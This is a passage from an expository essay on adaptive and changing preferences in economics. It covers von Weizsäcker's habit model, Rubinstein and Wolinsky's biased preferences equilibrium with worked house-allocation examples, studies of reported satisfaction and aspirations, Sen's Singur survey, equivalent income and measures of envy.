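Suppose she is used to four cups of each. She would refuse two coffees and fifteen teas, since 4/2 + 4/15 is about 2.27. No amount of tea would change this, because halving her coffee makes the first fraction 2 by itself. But she would accept three coffees and seven teas, since 4/3 + 4/7 is about 1.90. Once used to that, she would accept two coffees and fifteen teas, since 3/2 + 7/15 is about 1.97. Once used to that, she would refuse to go back to four of each.

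No sequence of improvements can take her back to where she started, because the product of her two quantities rises with every improvement. It must rise because if two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1. In this case the product goes from 16 to 21 to 30, and the function *V* is its square root.

### How realistic is the model?

Von Weizsäcker supports his hypothesis with evidence on habit. If preferences are adaptive, people who consumed more of something yesterday should want more of it today at the same prices. He cites a large literature on consumer demand that finds this. One of his historical examples is the potato. Prussian kings had to press it on their subjects, who later came to prefer it.

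People also get tired of things. Someone who wants fish after a week of meat and meat after a week of fish seems to have anti-adaptive preferences. Von Weizsäcker replies that economists should measure consumption over periods long enough to include the whole cycle. This resolves the food example, but it gives him some freedom to choose a period that suits the theory.

Litt, Khan and Shiv's findings are harder to reconcile with the theory. Participants who had missed out on a prize would pay extra for it but readily traded it away once they had it. If that pattern lasted, it would be anti-adaptive, and a person could repeatedly pay for something and then give it up. However, the theory concerns settled preferences, and the experiment tested people soon after a disappointment.

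Models of changing preferences also differ in whether people foresee the change. Day (1986), in *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing*, considers people who don't anticipate that experience will alter their preferences, and then people who do. Von Weizsäcker's consumers are in between, since they know their tastes will change but not exactly how. A coffee drinker who could foresee the whole path might accept two coffees and fifteen teas right away.

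### One refusal, several explanations

All these rules describe what happens to preferences, but an observer sees only choices. The decision theorist Brian Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, compares three models of the phenomenon and argues that existing theories of preference change, including those from logic, don't account for it adequately. He traces the difficulties to cases involving several decisions in several situations. To say that the fox's preferences changed, a theorist must compare the fox's choices before and after the failure, and assume that something else stayed the same.

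A fox who won't jump again may have changed his tastes, his beliefs or his view of what he is deciding. Suppose the value of a jump is the chance of success times the value of the grapes, minus the effort of jumping.

| Fox | Chance of success | Value of grapes | Cost of jumping | Value of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before failing | 50% | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| changed beliefs | 10% | 10 | 2 | −1 |
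| changed tastes | 50% | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| changed view of the decision | 50% | 10 | 6 | −1 |

The last fox used to think he was deciding only about supper. Now he thinks he is also deciding whether to look foolish in front of the crows, which adds 4 to the downside of trying. All three foxes walk away, and we can't tell from the refusal alone which of the numbers changed.

Whether the fox's change of preference counts as learning depends partly on the theorist's choice of model. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines the economist Gary Becker's claim that fixed, universal tastes can explain behaviour in general. In the first model, every change of preference comes from new information. The second also lets people's prior beliefs change, and the third lets their desires change too. A theorist who uses only the first model must therefore attribute the fox's change of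 preference to new information.

Even knowing what causes a preference to change may not settle how a person should plan for the change. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, gives one example in which beliefs drive the change and another in which the preference itself changes. For each example, he describes two scenarios that have the same standard economic model, yet different strategies seem reasonable in them.

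### Observations that would tell them apart

Two further choices would separate the three foxes in the table. In the first, the fox picks one of two lottery tickets, each with a 1% chance of winning. One is for the grapes and the other is for a piece of cheese he values at 5. He doesn't have to jump for either, so his confidence and his dignity don't affect his choice. The second choice is whether to jump when nobody is watching.

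| Fox | Ticket he picks | Does he jump in private? |
|---|---|---|
| changed beliefs | grapes | no |
| changed tastes | cheese | no |
| changed view of the decision | grapes | yes |

A fox who had only lowered his aspirations might, like one who had lost confidence, choose grapes over cheese when offered both but not jump for the grapes. A researcher could tell the two foxes apart by offering each a bet, payable in cheese, on whether a jump would succeed. A fox who wrongly believed the grapes were sour would choose the cheese, as if his tastes had changed, until someone gave him a grape to taste.

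The university could offer Anna a 1% chance of exchanging the cellar for the attic. If she turned it down even though it was free, private and easy to accept, that would probably mean she had stopped preferring the attic or had come to believe something bad about it. Letting her visit the attic would help to show which explanation was right.

The odds are deliberately low because putting the grapes within reach could revive the fox's desire, whereas a 1% ticket leaves them almost as unattainable as before. But even a remote chance may affect what people want, as it did in Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's study of restrictions. Anna might accept the ticket because she had wanted the attic all along, or because the ticket made her want it again.

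## Preferences that shift until everyone accepts what is available

Each rule for learned revision changes one person's preferences in response to her own situation. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (2021), in *Biased preferences equilibrium*, ask whether shifting everyone's preferences in the same way could make a group's wants fit what is available. They mention the fox and the grapes, but build their model to resemble how economists think about prices.

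Each person in the model has a fixed set of options. Each good has a weight that multiplies the value everyone puts on it. In a biased preferences equilibrium, everyone chooses their favourite option according to the weighted values, and all the choices are possible together. Rubinstein and Wolinsky suggest viewing a change in the weights as a change in a society's values or norms.

### Two people who want the same house

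Suppose Dora values house A at 4 and house B at 1, while Emil values them at 3 and 2, so both want A. If their values for B are multiplied by the same number λ, Dora still prefers A when λ is below 4, and Emil prefers B when λ is above 1.5, so any λ between these leaves each of them content with a different house.

Pricing A higher than B could also lead Dora to choose A and Emil to choose B, since Dora would pay up to 3 more for A and Emil would pay only 1 more.

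| Change | Dora's values (A, B) | Emil's values (A, B) | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | both want A |
| A costs 2 and B is free | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | Dora A, Emil B |
| everyone's value for B doubles | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | Dora A, Emil B |

In both methods, two people start out wanting the same house. The price changes their options, because choosing A now leaves them with less money. The weight leaves both houses free and makes B more attractive. The price or weight is the same for everyone, each person picks a favourite without considering what the other will do, and no further change is needed once the choices fit the supply. Rubinstein and Wolinsky describe only this end point, not how a society might reach it.

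Emil turns A down at its price because he would rather keep the money. The weight gives him no money, and by his original values he still prefers A (3) to B (2).

The two methods can also give A to different people, because prices depend on differences between values and weights depend on ratios. Suppose Dora values A at 10 and B at 8, while Emil values them at 3 and 2. Dora would pay up to 2 extra for A and Emil only 1, so she would get A if it cost between 1 and 2 more than B. But A is worth 1.25 times as much as B to Dora and 1.5 times as much to Emil, so he would get A if the weight on B were between 1.25 and 1.5.

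### Why suitable weights always exist for houses

Rubinstein and Wolinsky prove that if there are as many houses as people, and every house is worth something to everyone, an equilibrium always exists. They rely on Shapley and Shubik's model in *The Assignment Game I*, where people trade indivisible goods, such as houses or cars, for money. In that model, some list of prices always leads each person to choose a different house.

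A price is subtracted from a value, whereas a weight multiplies it, but logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If *v*ᵢ(*h*) is what house *h* is worth to person *i*, the house with the highest λ(*h*)*v*ᵢ(*h*) is also the one with the highest

ln *v*ᵢ(*h*) + ln λ(*h*).

So one can replace every value with its logarithm, use Shapley and Shubik's result to find prices *p*(*h*) that separate the buyers, and set λ(*h*) = *e*^(−*p*(*h*)). In the first example, Dora's log values are about 1.39 and 0, and Emil's are 1.10 and 0.69. Dora would pay up to 1.39 more for A, and Emil up to 0.41 more. Raising *e* to these two powers gives 4 and 1.5, the same limits as before.

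### Efficiency by the original preferences

Every equilibrium for houses is also Pareto efficient by the original preferences, meaning that no other assignment would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. To prove it, suppose person *i* gets house *h*ᵢ in equilibrium and would get *x*ᵢ under some other assignment. Since she chose *h*ᵢ,

λ(*h*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ) ≥ λ(*x*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

We can multiply these inequalities together for everyone. The equilibrium and the alternative assignment each use every house exactly once, so the same weights appear on both sides and cancel. The product of people's original values is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as under any other assignment. An assignment that made someone better off and nobody worse off would have a higher product, so no such assignment exists. In Dora and Emil's case, the product is 4 × 2 = 8 in equilibrium and 1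 × 3 = 3 if they swap.

In the chapter *Biased Preferences Equilibrium*, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) also prove the converse, that an assignment with the highest possible product is always an equilibrium. We therefore can't work out who gets which house from preference lists alone. If Emil valued B at 0.5 instead of 2, he would still rank A first, but the highest product would now come from giving him A.

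The efficiency result depends on what kind of shift the model allows. In a 2019 working paper, also called *Biased Preferences Equilibrium*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky let the common shift add to values as well as multiply them. One person values house *a* at 1 and house *b* at 0, and another values them at 2 and 3, so they initially want different houses. Suppose everyone's value for *a* is multiplied by 10 and everyone's value for *b* rises by 15 (numbers chosen here to fit their case). The first person now values the houses at 10 and 15, and the second at 20 and 18, so each chooses the house they originally liked less.

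Efficiency can also fail when people take up different amounts of space. Richter and Rubinstein imagine five drivers and two charging stations that are each available for one hour.

| Driver | Value of station *a* relative to *b* | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

In the only equilibrium, drivers 1 and 2 go to *a* and the others go to *b*. Station *a* has just enough time left for driver 4, who would rather be there. But any common shift that keeps driver 3 away from *a* also keeps driver 4 away, because driver 4's preference for *a* is weaker than driver 3's. If driver 5 needed 0.25 hours instead of 0.1, station *b* would be too full and there would be no equilibrium.

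### Ending up with less than one started with

Rubinstein and Wolinsky also apply their model to people who trade divisible goods at fixed prices. They show that if each extra unit of a good adds to a person's satisfaction, but no more than the previous unit did, suitable weights exist and the result is efficient by the original preferences. But it can still leave someone worse off, by those same preferences, than if she had kept her starting goods.

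This example follows their pattern with invented numbers. Dora and Emil each have four apples and two pears and can swap only one for one. Both value an apple at 1, but Dora values a pear at 2 and Emil values it at 3. Both therefore want to swap apples for pears, and neither will give up a pear for an apple.

If everyone's value for apples triples, Dora prefers apples to pears and Emil likes them equally. Dora trades her two pears for two of Emil's apples and is pleased, since the total value of her goods rises from 16 to 18 at the tripled apple values. By their original values, Dora's total falls from 8 to 6 and Emil's rises from 10 to 14. The outcome is still efficient, because Dora would originally have given at most two apples to get a pear back and Emil would have wanted at least three.

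In an ordinary market, Dora would have refused to trade one for one. The price would have settled at two apples per pear, leaving her with eight apples, which she values as much as what she started with.

Richter and Rubinstein give a case in which the poorer person does better. The poorer person starts with one unit of each of two goods, and the richer person starts with two units of each. Both prefer a lot of one good to a mixture, so no price alone can make their choices match the supply. With a suitable price and weights, the poorer person takes all three units of the good that both originally valued more, and the richer person takes all three units of the other. By their original utility function, the value of the poorer person's goods rises from 3 to 18, and the value of the richer person's falls from 12 to 9.

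### A shift for everyone or a private adjustment

In the earlier example with three rooms, Anna ended up in the cellar and came to like it best, while Boris and Carla kept their preferences. A common shift might not have been able to produce this result. Suppose they originally valued the rooms as follows.

| Person | Attic | Balcony | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Boris | 6 | 10 | 2 |
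| Carla | 10 | 4 | 6 |

For Anna to accept the cellar, its weight would have to be at least five times that of the attic. But then the cellar would be worth at least three times as much as the attic to Carla, and she would no longer want the attic. Doubling everyone's value for the cellar would work, but it would put Carla in the cellar and Anna in the attic. The allocation from the queue was efficient too, so not every efficient allocation is an equilibrium.

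If each person could have their own weights, any allocation could be an equilibrium. One would only have to give each person a large enough weight on whatever they happened to hold, which has the same effect as moving it to the top of their list. Rubinstein and Wolinsky call this result trivial, because a model that fits every possible allocation can't explain why one occurs and not another. The requirement that the shift be common to everyone is what gives their theory some content. (The fable can't show the difference, since it has only one fox.)

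Requiring the shift to be common to everyone also makes the theory easier to test. Emil's change of heart about B looks like sour grapes, but the theory requires that Dora, who got the house she wanted, also come to value B more relative to A. If only disappointed people change their minds, or if winners and losers move in opposite directions, the shift isn't common. In Kay and colleagues' election survey, a candidate's supporters and opponents adjusted in the same direction, which is closer to a common shift.

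A change in social norms is perhaps the most natural source of a common shift. In another of Rubinstein and Wolinsky's examples, people can give to a public fund or take from it, and they feel pride when they give and shame when they take. If together they would take out more than they put in, these feelings must come to matter more relative to consumption until the fund balances. The poorest then take enough to raise their consumption to a certain level, the richest give enough to lower theirs to a certain higher level, and people in between do neither. If pride and shame are equally strong, the two levels are the same, so everyone consumes the same amount.

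### What the model is for

The 2021 paper includes a disclaimer attributed to Rubinstein alone. He does not claim that societies should leave economic conflicts to resolve themselves through changes in preferences, or that there is evidence that they do. He calls the analysis a purely "conceptual endeavour", meant to show that something other than prices can bring order to an economic situation.

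In the working paper, which was a little more ambitious, Rubinstein and Wolinsky suggested their approach might help to analyse real situations in which prices or commands can't work. They also thought it was testable in principle, for instance by exposing people to a set of constraints over time and then finding out what they preferred. In their book *No Prices No Games!* (2024), Richter and Rubinstein describe economic models as fables and say they don't advocate any of the institutions they study.

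### Prestige and permission

Richter and Rubinstein have also modelled two ways of fitting people's choices to the supply without changing their preferences.

*The permissible and the forbidden* (2020) studies norms about what people may choose. Everyone picks their favourite from the same set of permitted options, and the set is as large as it can be without making the choices incompatible. When a family shares a pie, for example, the norm might be that nobody takes more than an equal share. Nobody envies anyone else, even by their original preferences, because each person could have chosen what the others chose. But this doesn't work for Dora and Emil, whose choices are incompatible whether A is permitted, in which case both choose it, or only B is, in which case both choose B.

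Richter and Rubinstein's *Back to Fundamentals* (2015) uses a public ranking of the options, which could represent prestige. In equilibrium, each person prefers what they have to everything that ranks lower. If A has more prestige than B, whoever has B may want A but can't move up to it, and whoever has A doesn't want B. Richter and Rubinstein prove in *Status and Indoctrination* (2024) that every Pareto-efficient allocation can be supported by some ranking of this kind.

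| What everyone shares | Who can get A in equilibrium | Do preferences change? |
|---|---|---|
| weights on the houses | Dora | yes |
| a set of permitted choices | no equilibrium | no |
| a ranking by prestige | Dora or Emil | no |

The choice of mechanism can matter even when more than one works. In *A Comparison to Game Theory* (2024), Richter and Rubinstein consider a committee with an odd number of members, who each take a position between far left and far right. Each member has a different favourite position, but a majority must take the same one. If the norm forbids every position to the right of the median member's favourite, she and everyone further right will choose that favourite, which gives it a majority.

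A common shift in preferences can never produce a majority at the median member's original favourite. If everyone's preferences move to the right, the median member and everyone to her right, who together form a majority, will want something further right than that. The same holds in reverse for a shift to the left. A strong enough shift can, however, produce a majority at either extreme.

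## What revised wants do to measured satisfaction

Rubinstein and Wolinsky could judge each outcome by people's original values because they had invented those values. A university housing office has to rely on its records, which may contain the lists students submitted before the lottery, the rankings they gave in a survey some months later, or only their answers to a question about how satisfied they are. Once students have revised their wants, these three measures can give different results.

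### One allocation, two sets of lists

In the earlier example, 100 people with random preference lists choose in turn from 100 goods and keep what they get. Every good has an owner, so the rank of a person's own good on her list is one more than the number of people she envies. With 324 envious pairs, each person envies 3.24 others on average, so people's goods rank about 4.2 on their original lists on average. All the figures in the table are calculated for this example and are not published results.

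| What each envious person does afterwards | Average place on original lists | First choices on original lists | Average place on revised lists | First choices on revised lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps her list | 4.2 | 50.5% | 4.2 | 50.5% |
| moves her missed first choice to the bottom | 4.2 | 50.5% | 3.7 | 67.3% |
| moves the good she holds to the top | 4.2 | 50.5% | 1 | 100% |
| draws a new random list once | 4.2 | 50.5% | 25.5 | 51% |

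While everybody keeps the same good, only the revised-list columns can change. They can change a great deal, and in the last row they move in opposite directions. A city that judged its school system only by the share of families with their first choice would report a slight improvement after a random redraw, even though the average place had worsened from 4.2 to 25.5.

Suppose a planner wants to know whether the queue is worth running instead of handing out the goods at random without asking anyone. By the original lists, the random handout is far worse. People's goods rank 50.5th on average, and only one person in a hundred can expect her first choice. But if everyone then moves what she holds to the top of her list, a survey gives an average rank of 1 and 100% first choices under both procedures, and the planner would conclude that asking people what they want makes no difference. If disappointed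 people redraw their lists instead, the planner might scrap the queue because the average rank is 25.5, although it served people well by the lists they had when they chose.

The survey could also mislead a university about what to build. Nobody originally ranked the cellar first, but now that Anna has changed her preference, each kind of room is one student's first choice. A university that designed its next residence from these answers would build as many cellars as attics, and new students, who haven't had time to get used to a cellar, might not want the cellars.

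Original lists can also be misleading. If students wrote theirs before seeing the rooms, some later changes will be corrections, as Narita thinks most of the changes in New York were. A planner would need both the original and revised lists, and some idea of why they differ.

### From four to seven

Reported satisfaction is harder to interpret than rankings, which are at least about the goods. Suppose Anna rates her room 4 out of 10 in October and 7 in March, though the room hasn't changed.

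Her tastes may have changed, so that she now prefers the cellar to the attic. Or she may still prefer the attic but expect less of a student room than she did, which means her aspiration level has fallen. She may also have undergone hedonic adaptation, in which the emotional effect of something that stays the same fades. The smell of damp upset her every evening in October, and by March she hardly notices it, though she would still move upstairs if she could. Finally, she may only be using the rating scale differently, perhaps because she has visited a friend in an awful flat and now keeps the lowest scores for places like that.

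A higher satisfaction answer is weak evidence that she has revised her wants, because it could rise for other reasons, whereas only a change of tastes would alter her preference list. An unchanged answer wouldn't show that her wants had stayed the same, since she might have come to like the cellar best while also becoming more demanding about rooms in general. Disappointment at getting something she ranked low could also hold her answer down, though Kloosterman and Troyan found mixed evidence for this effect.

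The wording of the question also matters. Answers to a question like the OECD's, which asks for a considered evaluation, probably depend more on a person's standards and less on whether the damp bothered her that morning.

### What people consider enough

Most economic research on aspirations concerns income, because people can state their standard as a sum of money. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, used interviews from the early 1990s with 4,462 residents of Switzerland. The residents rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10 and named the monthly household income they would consider sufficient in their circumstances. The income they named averaged 4,422 francs, while their actual income averaged 5,653 francs.

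Among people with the same income and similar personal characteristics, those who considered twice as much income sufficient were about 0.27 points less satisfied. Doubling actual income raised satisfaction by a similar amount. Stutzer therefore could not reject the hypothesis that only the ratio of sufficient to actual income matters. On that assumption, doubling the ratio lowers satisfaction by 0.29 points.

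If someone lost half her income and then halved her idea of what was sufficient, she would end up as satisfied as before. But people don't seem to adjust that far. In Stutzer's data, a 10% higher income went with aspirations only about 4.2% higher. If the same relationship held for one person over time, lower aspirations would cancel about 42% of the effect of losing half her income, and her satisfaction would fall by 0.17 points instead of 0.29. (This calculation is not Stutzer's.)

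Even that may be too optimistic about people who have suffered a loss. Stutzer also compared people who said their finances had been better or worse in the past, and concluded that aspirations rise faster and further after an improvement than they fall after a setback. The simple aspiration rule applied to Anna earlier used the same weight in both directions, so it may overstate how quickly she would lower her standard.

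Other people's circumstances also affect aspirations. Where average income in the community was 10% higher, aspirations were 2.3% higher among people who had contact with their neighbours and 1.2% higher among people who didn't. A higher cost of living could explain why aspirations were higher in both groups, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between them. Anna might likewise find it easier to be content with the cellar if she never visited Carla.

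This evidence comes mainly from comparing different people at one time, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Unhappy people may say they need more money because they think it would cheer them up, and a gloomy temperament might both lower satisfaction and raise demands. When Stutzer dropped the 137 people who rated their lives below 5, the link between aspirations and satisfaction weakened somewhat but did not disappear. He also tried to isolate differences in aspirations that came from the income of the surrounding community, but this gave very imprecise estimates when he let income and aspirations have separate effects, possibly because rich neighbours affect people's satisfaction directly.

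### Low goals that people meet

If people judged results only by their own standards, they could guarantee their satisfaction by aiming low. Cho and Johar (2011) tested this in *Attaining Satisfaction* with 134 students, who each picked a target return between 6% and 20% and then built a portfolio of fictitious shares. The researchers told every student that their portfolio had met their target.

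On a nine-point scale, students with low targets rated their satisfaction at 6.53 on average and students with high targets at 7.85. When Cho and Johar reminded students of their targets while giving them the result, the averages were 7.46 and 7.72, too close to count as different. When they instead reminded students of the full range of returns, the gap reappeared, with averages of 6.98 and 8.57. They infer that people spontaneously compare what they got with the best they could have got, unless something reminds them of their own goal.

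In a second experiment, which used word puzzles, the researchers again told all participants that they had met their goals. Among people who had just read that abilities are fixed, satisfaction averaged 3.99 for those with low goals and 6.97 for those with high goals. Among people who had read that abilities can grow, the averages were 5.40 and 5.89. Cho and Johar think that falling short of the best result bothers people less if they believe they can reach it later.

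Students with low targets also received lower returns, so these experiments don't show that low goals make people unhappy. The main analysis of the first experiment included only the 77 students whose targets were as low or as high as the researchers had expected from the instructions. This selection makes the groups less comparable than random assignment alone would, although the pattern was the same in the full sample.

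The effect of the reminder is more useful here. One sentence about their original target raised the low-target students' satisfaction by almost a point, with no change in their results and presumably none in their tastes. A housing office could similarly raise Anna's satisfaction score by first asking her to recall that in September she had only wanted somewhere dry. Showing her a photograph of the attic first would probably lower it.

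### Disability and unemployment

The best evidence on hedonic adaptation comes from panel studies, which survey the same people year after year and so include their answers from before something went wrong. In *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being*, Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little in the following years. But in *Does happiness adapt?*, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated, also from British panel data, that people recovered about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability.

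Unemployment also seems to have a lasting effect on satisfaction. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and colleagues analysed 15 years of answers from more than 24,000 people in Germany. Satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then rose again, but on average it did not return to its earlier level, even after they found new work.

So people do adapt, but often incompletely, and how much they adapt depends on the event and apparently also on the study's method. None of these studies shows that people changed their preferences. Someone who has got used to a wheelchair may be nearly as satisfied as before and still be willing to give up a lot to walk again. If Anna's feelings about her room recover in the same way, she will report more satisfaction while still ranking the cellar last.

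### The widows of Singur

The best-known example of answers that may have adapted to hardship comes from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted it in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, and Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Amartya Sen pointed out in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that 48.5% of the widowers had described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Leaving aside those who said they were ill, 45.6% of the widowers and none of the widows called their health indifferent.

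Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, so Sen did not believe that they were so much healthier. More generally, he explains in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) that people used to inequality who see no prospect of change may take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems feasible, which protects them from disappointment. Their deprivation then hardly registers in measures of happiness or satisfied desires, but they are still underfed or overworked.

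The Singur percentages alone can't establish that this happened. Showing that the widows understated their problems would require comparing their answers with medical examinations of the same people. A figure of exactly zero is also so extreme that it would help to know how the interviewers put the question and who else was in the room. And the widows may have answered about their families instead of themselves. Sen himself mentions the observation that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might reply with her view of how her family was doing.

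Sen also shows how a survey from this famine could mislead. One researcher asked people at relief kitchens which of their relatives had died, and found that more men than women had. But the people at the kitchens seem to have been disproportionately women, and a woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family because she has a husband rather than a wife. More complete records suggest that men and women made up much the same shares of the dead as in normal years.

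Later Indian data are mixed. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri, 2014) found 13% more illness among older widows than among older widowers in a 2004 national survey, the opposite of the pattern in Singur. This suggests that Indian widows don't always keep quiet about being ill, but it doesn't refute Sen, since the survey took place sixty years later and a question about particular illnesses may be less open to interpretation than one about "indifferent" health.

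Comparisons between rich and poor fit Sen's argument better. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, richer people in Indian health surveys tend to report more illness than poorer people, although poorer people die younger. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's answers with diagnostic tests and found that people substantially underreported hypertension and lung disease. But a person can have high blood pressure for years without symptoms, so many who didn't report it probably didn't know they had it and therefore hadn't adapted to it.

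In the *British Medical Journal* in 2002, Sen repeated his warning about self-reported health. The paper *In general, how do you feel today?* summarises the reply that people's own ratings are useful whatever a doctor would find, because how ill people feel largely determines whether they seek treatment. That is a good reason to collect the ratings, but a weak reason to use them to decide which district needs a clinic.

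Clark notes in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that Sen's idea has become popular in development ethics, but in a passage quoted by LibreTexts he judged that the available evidence gives it "only … limited support". Some of the clearer evidence comes from Tania Burchardt's analysis of young people in Britain born in 1970. According to LibreTexts, she found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so. A survey that asked only whether they were content with their choice could easily have missed this influence.

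### Telling the explanations apart

Stutzer and Frey (2004), in *Reported Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people's answers about their satisfaction are a good enough approximation of utility. If so, a rating of 7 has to mean roughly the same thing before and after a disappointment. Researchers can check this in several ways, but each works only under assumptions that adaptation can undermine.

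If Boris always gives high numbers and Anna always gives low ones, panel data cancel the difference by following each of them over time. They don't help if Anna's own use of the numbers changes, and the event under study may cause that change. In the interviews with UK residents mentioned earlier, major shocks appeared to alter what the points on the scale meant to people. Some of the recovery in satisfaction after a disability could therefore be a change in how people answer. Dissatisfied people may also stop taking part in the survey, which would make the rest look as if they had adapted.

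Vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* explains that two people in equally good health may give different answers because they have different thresholds, so one needs to feel better than the other before choosing a higher category. If both also rate the same vignette, a researcher can estimate their thresholds and adjust for them.

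Suppose Anna also rates the room of an imaginary student, Dana, whose room is small and dry and faces a wall. She gives it 3 in October and 6 in March, while her rating of her own room goes from 4 to 7. Both ratings rise by three points, so the usual correction would attribute the whole rise in her own rating to a change in how she uses the scale. But she would give the same answers if she had come to like small dark rooms, or had started to expect less of student rooms in general. In either case, the correction would remove the change the researcher wanted to find.

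The method also requires people to rate themselves by the standards they apply to others. In *Systematic measurement error in self-reported health*, Dasgupta tested this in India by comparing people's ratings with body measurements and physical performance tests, and the results support the use of vignettes. But no physical test measures how satisfying a room is. A researcher could instead ask Anna to rate something unrelated to her tastes, such as how dark a grey circle is. If her ratings of circles also drifted upwards, she would probably be using the numbers differently, but people may rate circles consistently without rating their lives consistently.

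Researchers can also ask people to rate their past again. Suppose Anna rated her satisfaction 4 in October and 7 in March, but in March she would give her October self a 6. Only one of the three points then looks like a real improvement, and the other two come from a change in how she uses the scale. This works only if she remembers how she felt. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2022) compared what people remembered with what they had said at the time. They found that happy people tended to overstate how much their lives had improved, while unhappy people overstated how much theirs had got worse. If Anna is content in March, she may remember October as worse than it was. She may also judge it by her current tastes.

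A researcher would learn more about her tastes by privately offering her a free exchange of rooms, like the lottery ticket for the attic, than by asking any of these questions. The offer wouldn't show how she feels or how she uses the scale.

### Equivalent income

In *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (2015), the economists Marc Fleurbaey, Koen Decancq and Erik Schokkaert propose measuring how well off people are by their equivalent income, rather than by comparing levels of reported satisfaction. To calculate it, one first picks a reference value, such as perfect health, for each thing that matters to people apart from income. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with the reference values, she would find just as good as her actual situation.

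Suppose Anna lives in the cellar on €1,000 a month, and the attic is the reference room. If she has no preference between that and living in the attic on €800, her equivalent income is €800. This figure depends only on her preferences between combinations of rooms and money, not on how cheerful or miserable she is about her situation.

| What changed between October and March | Place of the cellar on Anna's list | Reported satisfaction | Equivalent income |
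|---|---|---|---|
| her tastes moved towards the cellar | rises | probably rises | rises |
| her aspiration level fell | same | rises | same |
| her feelings adapted | same | rises | same |
| she used the scale more generously | same | rises | same |

Equivalent income therefore deals with three of the four explanations, but not with an adaptive preference. If Anna came to like the cellar so much that she would need €1,100 in the attic to be as well off, her equivalent income would rise from €800 to €1,100. Carla, who has the attic and €1,000, would still be at €1,000. A planner who used this measure to decide whom to help would now give Carla priority over Anna.

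The measure also requires researchers to find out what trade-offs people would make. They can ask directly, but people may have little idea what an attic is worth to them. They can also estimate the trade-offs from satisfaction surveys, and then the problem with the scale may return. Suppose that across many students, satisfaction rises by one point for each unit of the natural logarithm of income, and is 0.22 points lower in a cellar than in an attic. Anna's equivalent income *y*\* then satisfies

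ln *y*\* = ln 1,000 − 0.22,

which makes it about €803. If life in a cellar leads people to use the scale a little more generously and adds 0.1 to their answers, the estimated difference shrinks to 0.12 and *y*\* rises to about €887. Nobody's preferences have changed. Panel data can correct for students who always give high or low numbers, but not so easily for a change that living in the cellar brings about.

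Someone also has to choose the reference. Perfect health is a natural reference for health, but rooms have no such obvious one. If the cellar were the reference and Carla would accept it for an extra €300 a month, her equivalent income would be €1,300. Anna already lives in the cellar, so hers would be €1,000 both before and after her tastes changed.

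## What revised wants do to envy

Measuring envy in the economic sense avoids the problem with satisfaction scales, because it requires knowing only who has what and how each person ranks the goods. If everyone keeps the same goods, any change in envy must come from a change in someone's ranking.

Revising preferences can remove envy or create it. When Anna came to prefer the cellar, the division of the three rooms became envy-free by the revised preferences, though not by the original ones. Now suppose there are only two rooms, Anna's cellar and Boris's balcony room, and each of them starts out preferring their own. After a warm evening on Boris's balcony, Anna decides she would rather live there. The allocation is then envy-free by the original preferences but not by the revised ones.

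### Which revisions reduce envy

When everyone has one good, a person envies exactly the owners of the goods she ranks above her own. If she moves her own good up her list, or someone else's down, and leaves the rest in order, she stops envying the owners of any goods that hers overtakes and doesn't start envying anyone new. If she moves her own good down, or someone else's up, she may start envying more people but won't stop envying anyone. Reordering the goods above her own doesn't change whom she envies.

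A change of values that everyone shares can give one person less reason for envy and another person more. In the example with two houses, doubling everyone's value for house B left Emil content with it but also made his house more attractive to Dora. If the value of B had more than quadrupled, she would have envied him.

When only one person's preferences change, nobody else's envy can change. But *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) points out that moving goods around can make a bystander envious. Suppose Anna prefers her coffee to either Boris's tea or Carla's biscuits, but prefers tea and biscuits together to coffee. If Carla gives Boris her biscuits, Anna starts to envy him.

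Some of the envy that revision creates is easy to remove. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007) reports a 1974 result that in any efficient allocation at least one person envies nobody. If everyone in a finite group envied someone, we could move from each person to someone they envy until we came back to a person we had already met. Everyone in that loop would gain by taking the goods of the person they envy, so the allocation would not be efficient.

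Suppose that Anna, in the cellar, now wants Boris's balcony most, Boris wants Carla's attic, Carla wants the cellar, and each ranks their own room second. There are now three envious pairs, up from two just after the lottery. But if they rotate rooms, everyone gets their first choice. No exchange could have achieved this under the original lists.

### How many people and how much

Counts of envious people and envious pairs ignore how strongly anyone prefers what someone else has. Thomson describes a measure that adds up the gaps in value,

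*e*ᵢ = Σⱼ max[0, *u*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)],

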